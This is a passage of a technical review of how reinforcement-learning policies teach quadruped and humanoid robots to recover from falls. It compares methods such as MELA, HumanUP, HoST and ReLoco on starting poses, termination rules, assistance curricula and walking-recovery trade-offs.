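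Averaging two separately trained networks usually gives poor results, because the same neuron may have unrelated functions in each. Yang and colleagues therefore trained the experts and the gating network together, starting episodes from both the recovery poses and the trotting gait. They don't specify which termination rules applied in this stage, but the contact rule cannot have applied to episodes that started with the robot on its back.

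After this training, the experts specialized. One was most active when the robot rolled off its back, another when it rolled off its side, and others when it balanced, turned or trotted. Neither original policy had been trained to turn.

#### Tests on Jueying

In an indoor run, the robot tripped three times while following a target and resumed trotting within about a second each time, taking an average of 0.5 seconds to restore its posture and 0.4 seconds to return to trotting. Its body never rolled more than 27 degrees or pitched more than 40, so these were stumbles rather than complete falls. In an outdoor test on grass, the robot got up from a fallen pose and trotted off, then got up and continued after being knocked over. The manufacturer's fixed recovery sequence took more than 12 seconds to stand the robot up.

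These tests show that recovery and walking can work together on a real robot. Yang and colleagues don't report a success rate, so we can't tell how reliable the combination is or compare it with the figure of over 97 percent for ANYmal.

In simulation, MELA performed about as well at recovering from falls and trotting forward as a system that averaged the experts' outputs instead of their weights, but the output-averaging system steered poorly and left about half of its experts undertrained. The evidence therefore favors averaging weights for learning new skills such as turning, but not for getting up.

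### What decides when recovery takes over

In both systems, a learned network triggers recovery without a preset tilt limit. This works because the network's training includes states on both sides of a fall, even though the original walking data do not. The systems differ in what happens at the boundary.

| | ANYmal, 2019 | MELA, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | One behavior at a time | A mixture of all eight experts |
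| Inputs to the choice | All the behaviors' inputs and the previous choice | Body orientation, speed, rotation and the goal |
| Walking and recovery networks while the choice is learned | Frozen | Still learning |
| Training across the boundary | Selector only | Gating network and experts |

When ANYmal recovers from a fall, each behavior is trained to end in a pose close to those from which the next was trained to start. Self-righting ends with the feet under the body, standing up starts near that pose, and walking starts near the standing pose. The handwritten rules failed when they started a behavior before the robot was ready for it. The learned selector can use the joint angles to choose a better moment to switch, but because the behavior networks are frozen, it cannot train them to handle a badly timed switch.

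The self-righting network's training data came from drops, not from falls during walking, so a robot that trips at speed may be rotating or sliding in ways that are rare in that data. The selector's episodes include such falls, but the self-righting network can't learn from them. ANYmal coped with the kicks, so the mismatch was evidently tolerable on flat ground.

MELA's experts can adapt to these transitions because they continue to train, but this can also change their original skills. Lee and colleagues kept their networks separate partly so that they could test and fix each one on the real robot, which is harder with a network that exists for only a 25th of a second.

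In *Discovery of Skill Switching Criteria for Learning Agile Quadruped Locomotion*, Yu, Acero and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches on a Unitree A1. They froze five policies, one for fall recovery and one for each of four gaits, and trained only a gating network to blend their outputs. Training episodes lasted 10 seconds, with no early termination. The real robot could go directly from a fall to trotting. When a person switched between the same policies by hand, the robot failed on the change from bounding to galloping, and sometimes its power protection shut it down. When it didn't shut down, the operator could start the recovery policy, but then had to make another abrupt switch to resume trotting.

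This shows that frozen policies can be enough if something blends them well. The comparison was with manual switching, so it doesn't show whether blending is better than a learned selector.

### Which fallen poses to start from

MELA's nine poses are easy to understand, but a falling robot can land in many others. *Accessibility-Based Clustering for Efficient Learning of Locomotion Skills* (Zhang, Yu and Li, 2021) compares different sets of starting poses on a simulated Bittle, a small quadruped with eight joints.

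Researchers dropped the robot in random positions and recorded the poses in which it came to rest. For 1,000 of these poses, they measured how long a simple joint controller took to move the robot from each pose to every other. They scored each pair as e^(−t), where t is the time in seconds, so a pose reachable in half a second scores 0.61. An algorithm then grouped the poses so that the robot could quickly reach every pose in a group from the group's central pose. The researchers used the resulting 43 central poses as starting states.

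They tested the best of three training runs for each set on 500 new resting poses. The table shows four of the six sets.

| Starting poses in training | Stood up within 3 seconds |
|---|---|
| MELA's nine poses | 91.6% |
| One lying pose | 92.6% |
| Random resting poses | 94.6% |
| The 43 central poses | 99.4% |

Training from the nine poses worked no better than training from a single lying pose, and the results differed by only five test cases. A robot that starts in one position soon reaches others as it thrashes about, so adding a few poses by hand may help little. Training from the 43 central poses led to 3 failures, compared with 27 for random poses, and took a quarter less training. A random sample consists mostly of common resting poses, while the central poses give the robot more practice with rare ones.

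The test is limited because Yang and colleagues chose the nine poses for a larger robot with 12 joints. Every test also started with the robot at rest, so the results don't show whether it can recover in the middle of a fall.

*Stand, Walk, Navigate* (2025) generated a larger set of 100,000 fallen poses by dropping a wheeled quadruped from heights of 1 to 2 metres. A single recovery policy takes the robot from fallen to standing, without separate networks for self-righting and standing up.

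### Training on the fall itself

Episodes that start with the robot lying at rest leave out the fraction of a second between losing balance and hitting the ground. In *Guardians as You Fall*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a separate policy for the fall on a Unitree Go1. Its episodes started with the robot in the air, near its normal stance, or inverted with its feet on the ground, a pose that the Go1's legs allow. A simulated 10-kilogram ball sometimes hit the robot from the side. The reward favored soft impacts and let the robot roll from one stable pose to another.

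Wang and colleagues used labelled examples, rather than trial and error, to train a planning network that chooses among the robot's task, falling and recovery policies. They labelled the moment to start the falling policy by checking whether the body's acceleration had passed a threshold after a ball hit the robot, so a handwritten rule still influenced the network's choices.

They compared this system in simulation with leaving a hind-leg balancing policy in control during the fall and with switching the motors to passive damping. The table gives the average peak force, in newtons, on body parts other than the feet.

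| Fall | Falling policy | Balancing policy left on | Damping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off a 40 cm stage | 928 | 1,827 | 1,486 |
| Hit by a ball | 769 | 1,898 | 1,737 |
| Dropped in a random orientation | 33 | 1,614 | 1,173 |

In all three cases, the balancing policy caused harder impacts than damping. Responding to a fall without training for it can therefore be worse than not actively responding. This comparison was less clear on the real robot, where the balancing policy gave lower peak acceleration than damping at two of the four starting angles and slightly higher at the other two. The falling policy gave the lowest peak acceleration at all four. Wang and colleagues ran each alternative to the falling policy only once per angle to protect the robot.

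In *SAC-Loco*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025) trained a second, "safe" policy to regain balance from the states just before a failure. They collected these states by pushing and pulling a simulated robot while it ran a walking policy. When the robot fell over or its base touched the ground, the episode terminated and they saved the preceding 150 time steps as starting states for the safe policy.

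They then ran the finished safe policy from every saved state, recorded whether it recovered, and trained another network to predict the outcome. The safe policy takes over when the predicted chance of recovery falls below a threshold, so the switch depends on what the safe policy can do, not on tilt alone. However, the predictor trains only on runs that ended in failure, so it may be less reliable during long stretches of normal walking. The system is also designed to prevent falls, and its saved states stop at the failure, so it doesn't replace a policy for getting up.

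### Returning control to the walking policy

A recovery policy can succeed at its own task and still leave the robot in a state from which the next policy fails. The 2023 thesis *Learning Visuo-Motor Behaviours for Robot Locomotion Over Difficult Terrain* found this problem when a robot switched from walking to a difficult jump. Training an additional policy to prepare the robot for the jump raised the success rate to 82 percent, compared with 51.3 percent for the next best method.

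The recovery policy in *Agile But Safe* (2024) steers a fast-moving quadruped away from collisions rather than getting it up from the floor. Like a get-up policy, it must then hand control to another policy, so it is rewarded for keeping the legs near a low standing pose from which the fast policy can resume.

A simple threshold can also make control switch back and forth between the main policy and the recovery policy. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (2022) addresses this by returning control to the main policy only when the system predicts no further takeover within a set period. Frequent takeovers also limit what the main policy can explore during training.

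### Rough ground and robots that can walk upside down

The 2019 controller's restriction to flat ground affected both its training data and its height estimate. *Stand, Walk, Navigate* counts a robot as recovered when its body has enough clearance above the local terrain and is close to level, with all four feet in contact. During training, its critic also receives 187 measurements of the surrounding ground, which the policy doesn't need on the real robot. *Learning an Adaptive Fall Recovery Controller for Quadrupeds on Complex Terrains* (2024) likewise targets rocky ground, steep slopes and gaps, which earlier recovery research had barely addressed.

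Better starting states did not remove the need to tune rewards. In *Learning Arm-Assisted Fall Damage Reduction and Recovery for Legged Mobile Manipulators*, Ma, Farshidian and Hutter (2023) still called it arduous to find rewards that make a robot get up without jerky motions.

Some designers use one policy for everything, which avoids switching between separate recovery and walking controllers. *Around the World* (2026) does this on MiNI-Q, a 270-gram quadruped whose legs can support it either way up. The same network runs in flight, on landing and while walking, with no selector. Because the robot can also walk upside down, training doesn't have to treat that position as a fall.

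## Humanoids trained to get up: HumanUP and HoST

A quadruped lying on its belly already has its feet close to where they need to push, but a humanoid on its back has to sit up, get its feet under its body and rise onto two small soles, often with help from its hands, elbows or knees. At the DARPA Robotics Challenge, a US government competition for disaster-response robots, 26 of 46 trials included a fall, and people had to step in after 25 of the falls. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites these figures and introduces HumanUP, a training method that taught a real Unitree G1 to get up. *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures* (Huang, Ren and colleagues, 2025), released the same month, introduces a different method, HoST, for the same robot.

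### Why starting on the floor is not enough

PPO finds new behavior by adding random noise to the policy's output. In walking, the reward for matching the commanded speed shows within a fraction of a second whether a change helped. Getting up gives much poorer feedback. As He and colleagues point out, the torso may have to tilt down for seconds before it can come up, so progress can look like failure. The motion also has no repeating rhythm, and almost any part of the body may need to push against the ground, so designers can't freeze the arms or simplify their shapes, as they often do for walking.

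According to Huang and colleagues, the main obstacle in learning to stand up is getting from lying down to a stable kneel. Their simulated G1 stood up from flat ground in over 99 percent of tests when its training included a temporary upward pull, and never when the pull was removed. Replacing the pull with a reward for reaching unfamiliar states helped only partly. Without the pull, kneeling was missing from the training data because no episode started in a kneel and random noise almost never led to one. Termination wasn't the cause, since the episode rules were the same with and without the pull.

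A policy that learns to get up may do so in a way that would damage a real robot. Xialin He and colleagues trained a G1 with rewards that Tao and colleagues designed in 2022 for animated characters. In simulation, it got up from 99 percent of face-down poses, more than HumanUP did. But its commands were about 30 times as jittery, and the robot kept jumping after it had stood up.

### HumanUP: finding a motion, then slowing it down

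HumanUP first finds a way for the robot to get up, then makes the motion safe in a later stage. In the first stage, episodes start from one standard lying pose, with some standing poses mixed in to speed up learning. The standing starts presumably help as the mid-flip starts did in *DeepMimic*, by letting the critic learn early that reaching the goal has high value. The ground is flat, the robot's collision shapes are simple, and the penalties on torque and jerky movement are weak. The policy earns reward when the robot raises its head and body, puts more weight on its feet, and moves its left and right sides similarly.

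This stage took about 5 billion simulated steps, roughly 30 times as many as Rudin and colleagues' ANYmal needed to learn to climb stairs. The resulting motion takes less than a second, which is too fast for the real robot.

He and colleagues then stretched the motion to 8 seconds and trained a second policy to imitate it. Copying is easier than discovery, because the policy gets feedback on its pose at every step. They could therefore make everything else harder:

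- strong penalties on torque, joint speed and abrupt commands
- the robot's full collision shapes
- rough and sloping ground, with randomized physical properties
- thousands of different starting poses instead of one

To create the poses, they randomized the joint angles of a lying robot, dropped it from half a metre and let it settle for 10 simulated seconds. They made 20,000 face-up and 20,000 face-down poses this way and used half of each set for training and half for testing.

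A motion slowed by a factor of four still required large torques and high joint speeds, and training on a motion slowed by a factor of ten didn't converge.

A robot lying face down first rolls onto its back using a separate policy, which He and colleagues trained in the same two stages. The table shows success rates in simulation on the poses set aside for testing.

| Training | Getting up from face up | Rolling over | Getting up from face down |
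|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 95.3% | 94.4% | 92.1% |
| One starting pose throughout | 65.4% | 37.3% | 30.3% |
| First stage only | 24.8% | 43.5% | 27.6% |

A policy trained in a single stage, with all the penalties and random poses from the beginning, didn't learn to get up at all. So varied starting poses helped a great deal once the robot had a motion to follow, but it had to find that motion first.

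A single starting pose worked much better for Bittle, the small quadruped, than in HumanUP, probably because Bittle reached other poses by thrashing around. HumanUP's second stage rewards the robot for staying close to one motion, so it has less incentive to explore other poses.

#### Tests on the real G1

HumanUP's tests with the G1 covered concrete, brick, stone tiles, muddy grass, a grassy slope and snow. With HumanUP, the robot got up from its back in 47 of 60 trials (78.3 percent), compared with 25 of 60 (41.7 percent) with the manufacturer's controller, which plays back a handmade sequence. HumanUP also rolled the robot over from face down in 98.3 percent of trials, which the manufacturer's controller couldn't do.

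The handmade sequence worked on firm, flat concrete. On brick and tiles, the robot's hands sometimes got stuck between bumps, and on the slope it couldn't pull itself into a squat. HumanUP relied more on the legs, whose motors are stronger, and took about 6 seconds instead of 11. It failed mostly when the robot placed its feet unstably on the slope or slipped on snow.

One version of HumanUP was trained with simplified collision shapes in both stages. It succeeded in 94 percent of simulated tests with the full shapes, but failed all five trials on flat ground with the real robot. The researchers suspect that the policy relied on contacts that didn't happen on the real robot.

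### Starting part of the way up

He et al. also trained simulated robots that started sitting on stairs or leaning against a wall. Training converged about four times faster than when the robots started lying down. They attribute this to the extra support, which makes getting up easier. These starts also skip much of the difficult work of raising the torso from the ground.

HoST partly supports this explanation. Huang and colleagues trained the G1 in four settings: on flat ground, on a gentle slope, with its trunk supported by a platform 20 to 92 centimetres high, and with its trunk against an inclined wall. The platform was the only setting in which the robot learned to stand without the upward pull.

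The support a starting position provides probably matters more than whether it involves a wall, which may explain why the wall results seem to conflict. HoST's robot failed at the wall without the pull, but the walls in HoST ranged from about 14 to 84 degrees. If these angles were measured from the floor, a robot against the shallowest wall was nearly lying down.

### HoST: help that disappears

HoST trains the robot without a separate discovery stage or a motion to copy. The simulator helps by pulling up on the robot's base with 200 newtons, about 58 percent of the G1's weight. The pull acts only when the trunk is nearly vertical, so the robot has to learn to sit up by itself before it gets help with kneeling and standing.

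The pull drops by 20 newtons whenever an episode ends with the robot's head high enough, and ten such reductions remove it. This is an assistance curriculum, in which a helping force fades as the policy improves. In HAFO's force curriculum, the rope instead pulls harder over time, because hanging is the situation the policy has to learn.

The assistance changes the training data but not the reset distribution. Episodes still begin with the robot lying, sitting or leaning, but it gets as far as kneeling and standing in more of them, so the policy can practise balancing in those positions. PPO discards old batches as training continues, and in the new ones the robot reaches the same positions with less help.

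#### Several critics

Huang and colleagues divide the task into righting the body, rising and standing, according to the height of the robot's base. Each stage uses different rewards. When a single critic covered all the rewards, the robot never learned to stand in any setting.

HoST therefore uses four critics, for the task itself, the style of movement, physical limits, and behavior after standing up. It combines their advantages as

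A = Σ wᵢ × (Aᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

where Aᵢ is the advantage according to critic i, μᵢ and σᵢ are its average and standard deviation in the current batch, and wᵢ is a weight that the designers choose. Dividing by σᵢ puts the four on a common scale, so a group of rewards with large numbers can't drown out the rest.

#### Limits on the motion

HoST also reduces the robot's strength during training. At each step, the policy's output a, between −1 and 1, sets a joint's target relative to its current position p:

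target = p + β × a

The PD controller's torque is roughly proportional to the distance between the joint's target and actual positions, so β limits the torque. With HoST's hip stiffness of 150 newton-metres per radian, the limit is about 150 newton-metres when β is 1 and 38 when it is 0.25.

Training starts with β at 1 and lowers it by 0.02 under the same condition that reduces the pull. Reaching the minimum of 0.25 takes 38 reductions, so the motion keeps getting gentler well after the assistance has gone. A version without this limit moved much more abruptly, scoring 9.5 for roughness on flat ground compared with 2.9 for the full method.

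Another component, smoothness regularization, penalizes the network if its output changes sharply between one observation and a point partway to the next. In simulation it looks almost unnecessary, but on the real G1 it made a large difference:

| Version and test | Ground | Platform | Wall | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full HoST, simulation | 99.5% | 99.8% | 94.2% | About 98% |
| Without smoothing, simulation | 92.3% | 99.8% | 97.8% | 98.8% |
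| Full HoST, real robot | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Without smoothing, real robot | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

Twenty successes in a row are strong evidence that the method works, though a method that fails 10 percent of the time would still produce such a run about one time in eight. The result isn't directly comparable to HumanUP's 78.3 percent success rate, which includes trials on snow and mud.

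The real robot also stood up in every trial with loads of up to 10 kilograms, and in two of three trials with 12 kilograms. Outdoors, it got up on grass and from leaning against a tree. Some outdoor attempts failed because the robot hit something nearby as it rose from a seat. The policy has no camera or other sensor to detect its surroundings.

### Other forms of assistance

*AGILE* (Zhao, Cathomen and colleagues, 2026) describes NVIDIA's software for training humanoids, which includes a "virtual harness" that pushes the robot's base toward a target height and twists it toward upright. Like HAFO's rope, the harness works as a spring with a damper, but a curriculum reduces its strength to zero, either on a fixed schedule or only when enough of the robots are standing. Zhao and colleagues trained a G1 to walk at different body heights with and without the harness. With it, training recovered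 sooner from an initial phase of negative rewards and reached a higher final reward. That test doesn't show how much the harness helps with getting up, for which HoST's ablation is better evidence.

*Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (Poddar, McCrory and colleagues, 2026) provided the help through the motors. Its simulated Unitree H1-2 started with joint torque limits ten times those of the real robot, so it could push itself off the ground in ways the hardware couldn't. Training then lowered the limits to their real values. Temporary assistance is still used for heavy robots. *ReLoco* (Fu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used it to train the 64.5-kilogram Tiangong 3.0.

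#### Rewards based on balance

Poddar and colleagues also gave the critic measures of balance that the policy itself doesn't receive. One is the capture point, the spot where the robot would have to step to stop itself from falling. A simple model places it at

capture point = x + v / √(g / h)

where x is the horizontal position of the centre of mass, v is its horizontal velocity, h is its height and g is gravitational acceleration. If the centre of mass is 0.9 metres up and moving forward at 0.5 metres per second, the capture point is 15 centimetres ahead of it. The policy earns more reward when this point lies within the area covered by the feet.

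The full method recovered in 93.4 percent of 10,000 simulated trials, while a reduced version without the balance measures never got up. Poddar and colleagues conclude that these measures were critical, but the reduced version also lacked the training curriculum, which included the extra motor strength. HoST's robot failed to get up from the ground when only its assistance was removed, so the missing curriculum could explain much of the reduced version's failure.

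### Resets and terminations for walking and standing up

NVIDIA's software includes both walking and stand-up tasks, so comparing their settings shows what changes when a robot starts on the floor. The table draws on the paper and NVIDIA's *Task System* documentation for the Booster T1, another humanoid.

| Setting | Walking | Standing up |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Drawn from a uniform range around the default pose | Drawn from a stored set of fallen poses |
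| Forbidden contact on the base | Ends the episode | Cannot apply to a robot that starts on the floor |
| Time-out | 30 s | 15 s |
| Joints under the policy's control | Legs | Whole body |
| Discount per step | 0.99 | 0.995 |

The stored poses save computing time, because every 15-second episode would otherwise need about 2 extra seconds of simulation for the fall. The software records them before training by letting robots fall for 2.5 seconds on each kind of terrain. The higher discount factor suits a task in which standing comes late, because a reward 250 steps away keeps 29 percent of its value instead of 8 percent.

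The standing-up task must have failure conditions, because the paper reports "bad terminations" in it, but the documentation doesn't list them. A robot struggling on the floor mostly collects penalties, so the policy may learn to end the episode early by failing, as in any task where a typical step has a negative reward.

The usual remedy is a large penalty for terminating, 500 points in HumanUP's first stage. Zhao and colleagues instead keep the critic's predicted value at the end of the episode, as at a time-out, and subtract a fixed amount for a failure:

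target = reward + 0.99 × predicted value of the final state − 5

The formula uses the ordinary discount of 0.99. Failing is then always worse than the critic's estimate for continuing, even when that estimate is negative. In five runs of the T1 stand-up task, the formula led to fewer bad terminations than a hand-tuned penalty, and the results varied less between runs. Zhao and colleagues warn that a critic with poor estimates can feed errors back into training.

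They still generally advise ending an episode when the robot has fallen, to avoid wasting computation on "hopeless trajectories". But whether a fall makes a trajectory hopeless depends on what the policy is learning to do, as their own stand-up task shows.

Poddar and colleagues use more specific termination rules. Torso contact with the ground ends an episode only if the force is dangerously high. An episode also ends if the robot's centre of mass fails to rise for two seconds. This second rule removes useless struggling, but it could cut off a slow recovery in which the robot first has to roll over or free an arm. About 7 percent of the full policy's episodes ended under the second rule.

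### Getting up from new poses

HumanUP's test poses were new to the policy, but they came from the same dropping procedure as the training poses. The 95 percent success rate shows that the policy can get up from new poses similar to those it trained on, but doesn't show that it can handle other kinds. Poddar and colleagues tested a real H1-2 from lying, sitting, kneeling and crouching positions, all of which were also included in training. It stood up in all ten trials, but in three of them its joints then oscillated rapidly and the operators intervened for safety.

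Huang and colleagues offer better evidence that a policy can get up from poses it wasn't trained on. Their policies trained from face-down starts could also get up from lying on one side, without any adjustment. But when they trained one policy on both face-up and face-down starts, performance got worse. The two starts require very different movements, and they suggest that data from one interfered with learning from the other. HumanUP avoids this conflict by using a separate policy for rolling over.

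Pushes also make getting up harder. In a second simulator, Poddar and colleagues' robot recovered from every start when it was not pushed. With pushes above 100 newtons, it recovered less than a quarter of the time from sitting or lying on its back. From standing or squatting, it still recovered more than half the time at 200 newtons.

How often training starts from each fallen pose matters, as well as which poses are included. According to *UniReLo* (2026), choosing poses and terrains uniformly can fill the data with trivial cases and impossible combinations. Its training system starts more often from combinations with low rewards or few previous visits, and from poses whose success rate varies with the terrain. For example, a pose with a 90 percent success rate on flat ground and 10 percent on a slope gets extra weight, because the policy can recover from it in some conditions. A pose from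 which the robot always fails to get up gets no bonus for variation, but its low reward still makes the system choose it more often, so the system may keep trying some starts from which recovery is impossible.

### Getting up with a new body

Huang and colleagues adapted HoST to the Unitree H1 and H1-2 with minor changes to its settings. These larger robots leaned more on their upper bodies and needed stiffer joints to make up for weak motors. The training method can therefore work on another body, but each robot still needed its own policy.

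*Learning to Get Up Across Morphologies* (2025) tests whether one policy can control a robot it never trained on. The study used seven simulated humanoids, 48 to 81 centimetres tall and weighing 2.8 to 7.9 kilograms. The policy controls only five kinds of joint, with the left and right sides moving together, and receives no description of the body. Each policy trained for just 600,000 steps, which suggests that having fewer independent joints makes it much easier to find a way to get up. But in HumanUP's tests, forcing both sides to move together lowered the success rate for rolling over from 94 to 76 percent.

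When trained on six robots and tested on a seventh, the policy succeeded 72 percent of the time on Wolfgang but only 17 to 42 percent on the other six. Choosing the training robots carefully helped more than adding as many as possible. Success on Wolfgang rose from 37 percent with one training robot to 86 percent with four, then levelled off and dipped slightly with six. Training on three very different robots, with no intermediate designs, gave a success rate of at most 16 percent.

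Shared training also helped one of the robots included in it. NUGUS, the tallest of the seven, couldn't reliably learn to get up when it trained alone, but it succeeded 81 percent of the time when training included data from other robots. The other robots may have helped much as assistance does, by letting the policy find a workable motion on an easier body first.

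## Walking and recovery in one policy, or in several

HumanUP and HoST train policies that only get a robot onto its feet. A working robot also has to walk, both before and after a fall. Its designers can train one policy for walking and getting up, or train several and switch between them, as the early selector for ANYmal did. A single policy might walk worse because it spends part of its training on the floor.

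### What fallen starts might cost

#### Rewards that assume the robot is upright

Walking rewards usually favor a level torso and penalize contact on anything but the feet. A robot on its back is penalized whatever it does, and may be penalized more when it pushes up on its elbows and knees. Most designers therefore switch rewards according to posture.

The conflict doesn't always prevent one policy from learning both walking and recovery. In *Unified Walking, Running, and Recovery for Humanoids via State-Dependent Adversarial Motion Priors*, Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) used the same task reward, including its terms for posture and falling, in every position, and their G1 still learned to get up, walk and run. But they didn't train a version with switched rewards, so the size of the conflict remains unmeasured.

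*KungfuAthleteBot* tests whether recovery rewards make normal motion worse. It adds rewards for height and body orientation only when the robot's shoulders are at the wrong height. These rewards left the tracking error on a five-minute tai chi routine essentially unchanged.

#### Easy reward from staying still

If failing no longer ends the episode, a policy can skip the difficult part of its task and lose little. Yang, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Stubborn* on a G1 that copies recorded motions and gets up after falls. When the robot's height is off by more than 25 centimetres or its orientation by more than 90 degrees, the episode ends with a probability of 0.005 at each step. If the robot stays outside those limits, the episode continues for 200 steps on average, or 4 seconds, roughly the time the robot needs to get up.

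Setting the probability to zero raised the average error in body position from 48.9 to 56.3 millimetres. The policy tended to replace difficult passages with easier, more stable movements. Its joint-angle error fell, so a designer who tracked only that error would have missed the problem.

Yang and colleagues also tried a fixed grace period, under which an episode ended only after 200 consecutive steps outside the limits. The policy trained this way recovered from 39 of 40 hard pushes by the stricter of two criteria, compared with 36 for the random rule. But it sometimes stood still during a difficult part of the motion and rejoined afterward.

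Whether a walking policy has the same incentive depends on the commanded speed. The main speed reward in ReLoco, the system that Fu and colleagues built for the Tiangong 3.0, is exp(−4 × error²). A robot that stands still when told to walk at 1 metre per second earns 2 percent of the maximum, but at 0.25 metres per second it earns 78 percent. ReLoco adds a second speed reward that falls faster as the error grows, which reduces the incentive to stand still.

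#### Fewer samples of walking

*KungfuAthleteBot* gives the clearest measurement of the extra training that a combined policy needs. Some of its episodes start from the reference motion and others from a stored fallen pose. The combined policy was about as accurate as one trained only to follow the motion, but it needed about 16,000 updates instead of 2,500.

If half of the episodes started from a fall, the loss of ordinary samples should roughly double the training time. Most of the sixfold increase therefore probably comes from the difficulty of learning to get up. The comparison changes the termination rule and the rewards as well as the starting states, so it measures their combined effect on training time.

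In the same experiments, each episode that started with the robot fallen ended after one step under the ordinary termination rule. With 3 seconds of tolerance but no mix of fallen and ordinary starts, episodes lasted about 150 steps, or 3 seconds, because the robot used up its tolerance without standing.

#### Two styles of movement in one network

Walking is rhythmic and recovery is not, so the two tasks may push a shared network in different directions. *Towards Adaptive Humanoid Control via Multi-Behavior Distillation and Reinforced Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this by comparing the updates each task would make to the network. On its scale, 1 means the updates point the same way, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means they are opposed.

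The average was 0.25 with one critic for both tasks and 0.33 with a separate critic for each. On average, the tasks were weakly aligned rather than in conflict. However, the network had already learned both skills by copying, so the figures don't show how much the tasks conflict when a policy learns them from scratch.

Sharing one critic did more visible harm, because recovery had larger rewards than walking and training tended to neglect walking. Separate critics, combined with a method that removes the conflicting part of each update, kept the rewards for both tasks high.

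Using a network with specialized parts seems to speed up learning more than it improves the robot's ability to recover. *StableMimic* (2026) uses a mixture of experts, a network that combines several specialized subnetworks. Its rewards settled earlier in training than those of a plain network, but the plain network still recovered from 98 of 100 falls.

### A walking-only policy against a merged one

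Zhao and colleagues also compare their combined policy directly with one that can only walk, which few studies do. They trained one policy to walk and another to get up, both on flat ground. They then trained a third to copy whichever of the two suited the robot's current state, starting some episodes with the robot standing and others with it fallen. They continued training this third policy by reinforcement learning on rougher terrain.

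The table shows how often a simulated G1 crossed 8 metres of ground within 20 seconds.

| Policy | Flat | Slope | Hurdles | Scattered blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking only | 97.1% | 0% | 16.1% | 12.7% |
| Merged, by copying | 99.3% | 16.0% | 75.6% | 70.2% |
| Merged, after more training | 99.2% | 97.5% | 92.2% | 96.9% |

Merging walking and recovery into one policy did no visible harm on flat ground and helped a great deal elsewhere. But a fall ended the trial for the walking-only policy, while the merged policies could get up and continue. The test shows only that a robot that can get up reaches its destination more often, not whether it walks as smoothly or follows its commanded speed as closely as it would with the walking-only policy.

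The merged policy may also have learned to walk better. Zhao and colleagues report that it recovered from near-falls that the original walking policy couldn't handle. But the merged policy learned by copying, so the first two rows give little evidence about what happens when designers simply add fallen starts to ordinary training.

### ReLoco: one policy with two motion priors

ReLoco trains a single policy to walk, run, get up and then resume the commanded speed. Its main idea is to use separate training signals for upright and fallen robots.

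Much of the signal comes from an adversarial motion prior. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a fifth of a second of movement and learns to output 1 for recorded motions and −1 for the policy's own. The policy then earns

style reward = max(0, 1 − (D − 1)² / 4)

where D is the discriminator's output. Movement that the discriminator takes for a recording earns 1, and movement it confidently rejects earns 0. In *DeepMimic*, by contrast, the robot has to match a particular frame at a particular moment, which makes little sense after an unplanned fall.

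Fu and colleagues count the robot as upright if its torso is at least 0.9 metres high and tilted by no more than about 46 degrees. The discriminator compares upright movement with recordings of walking and running, and all other movement with recordings of getting up, using a separate output for each comparison.

The task rewards change at the same limits. Upright robots are rewarded for speed and posture and penalized for non-foot contacts, while fallen robots are rewarded for raising their torsos and penalized for rising too fast. PPO also rescales the advantages separately for upright and fallen robots, much as HoST does for its critics. The walking policy never receives the upright-or-fallen label, so the finished robot doesn't need to switch between walking and recovery modes.

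#### Starts, pushes and terminations

In ReLoco, half of the simulated robots start from a random frame of a get-up recording, anywhere from lying down to nearly upright. The other half start from the full library of walking, running and get-up motions. Every 15 to 20 seconds, a shove changes the robot's speed by up to 5 metres per second forward or backward and 3 metres per second sideways. Rudin's ANYmal received shoves of at most 1 metre per second. ReLoco's shoves are hard enough to cause complete falls, so the policy also trains on recovering while the robot is still moving.

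The recordings had to be physically possible to be useful. Fu and colleagues had a simulated robot imitate them, then used its movements in place of the originals. Across 43 motions, part of the robot was below the floor 29 percent of the time in the originals and under 1 percent of the time in the replacements. Logged get-up success rose from about 85 to 95 percent.

Early in training, a pull on the head helps the fallen robot get up. The pull starts at 400 newtons, 63 percent of the robot's weight, and shrinks to zero once the robot usually succeeds. Without it, the robot still learned to get up, but its success rate took about 16,900 updates to pass 80 percent. With the pull, training had removed all assistance by about 1,900 updates. HoST's robot, by contrast, never learned to stand from flat ground without help. ReLoco's get-up frames probably explain much of the difference, because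 they supply the half-risen positions that HoST's robot could reach only with a pull.

The paper penalizes terminations but doesn't list what triggers them. The penalty equals the reward for about 3.3 seconds of perfect speed tracking. The recovery tests ran without early termination.

#### What the ablations found

Fu and colleagues trained each of four versions once and tested them after 20,000 updates. In the get-up test, the robot started from a settled fallen pose and had 5 seconds to rise. In the push test, a force of 1,600 to 2,000 newtons pushed the moving robot's torso for 0.3 seconds, enough to change the speed of a free body of the robot's mass by 7 to 9 metres per second. The robot had to stand up again and then follow its commanded speed closely for 5 seconds.

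| Version | Speed error (m/s) | Got up | Recovered from push and resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No motion prior | 0.072 | 0% | 8.2% |
| One prior for all movement | 0.860 | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Separate recordings, one output | 0.149 | 90.2% | 93.4% |
| Full ReLoco | 0.127 | 96.80% | 96.96% |

When all the recordings were pooled, the robot got up reliably but walked at the wrong speed. Lu and colleagues had predicted, without testing it, that a shared prior would degrade both kinds of movement. In ReLoco, the degradation was almost entirely in walking. Separating the recordings removed most of it, even though the same network still produced both movements. The conflict therefore seems to come more from the training signal than from the network's capacity.

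This comparison included no walking-only policy. The version without a motion prior comes closest, because it never learned to get up, and its speed error was little more than half ReLoco's. But it had the same fallen starts and recovery rewards as the others. The prior also accounts for half of the total reward, so some loss of speed accuracy would be expected even if the robot never fell. With the prior, ReLoco's joint movements stayed much closer to the recordings. To isolate the effect of fallen starts, a designer would have to keep the walking prior and remove only the fallen starts, the falls and the recovery rewards.

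Fu and colleagues compared ReLoco with HoST, a recovery specialist they retrained on the same robot. HoST got up from 99.9 percent of random fallen poses, compared with 98.3 percent for ReLoco, and took 1.6 seconds to ReLoco's 2.0, but it did more than three times as much mechanical work. Learning to walk as well reduced ReLoco's ability to get up only slightly.

#### Kicking the Tiangong 3.0

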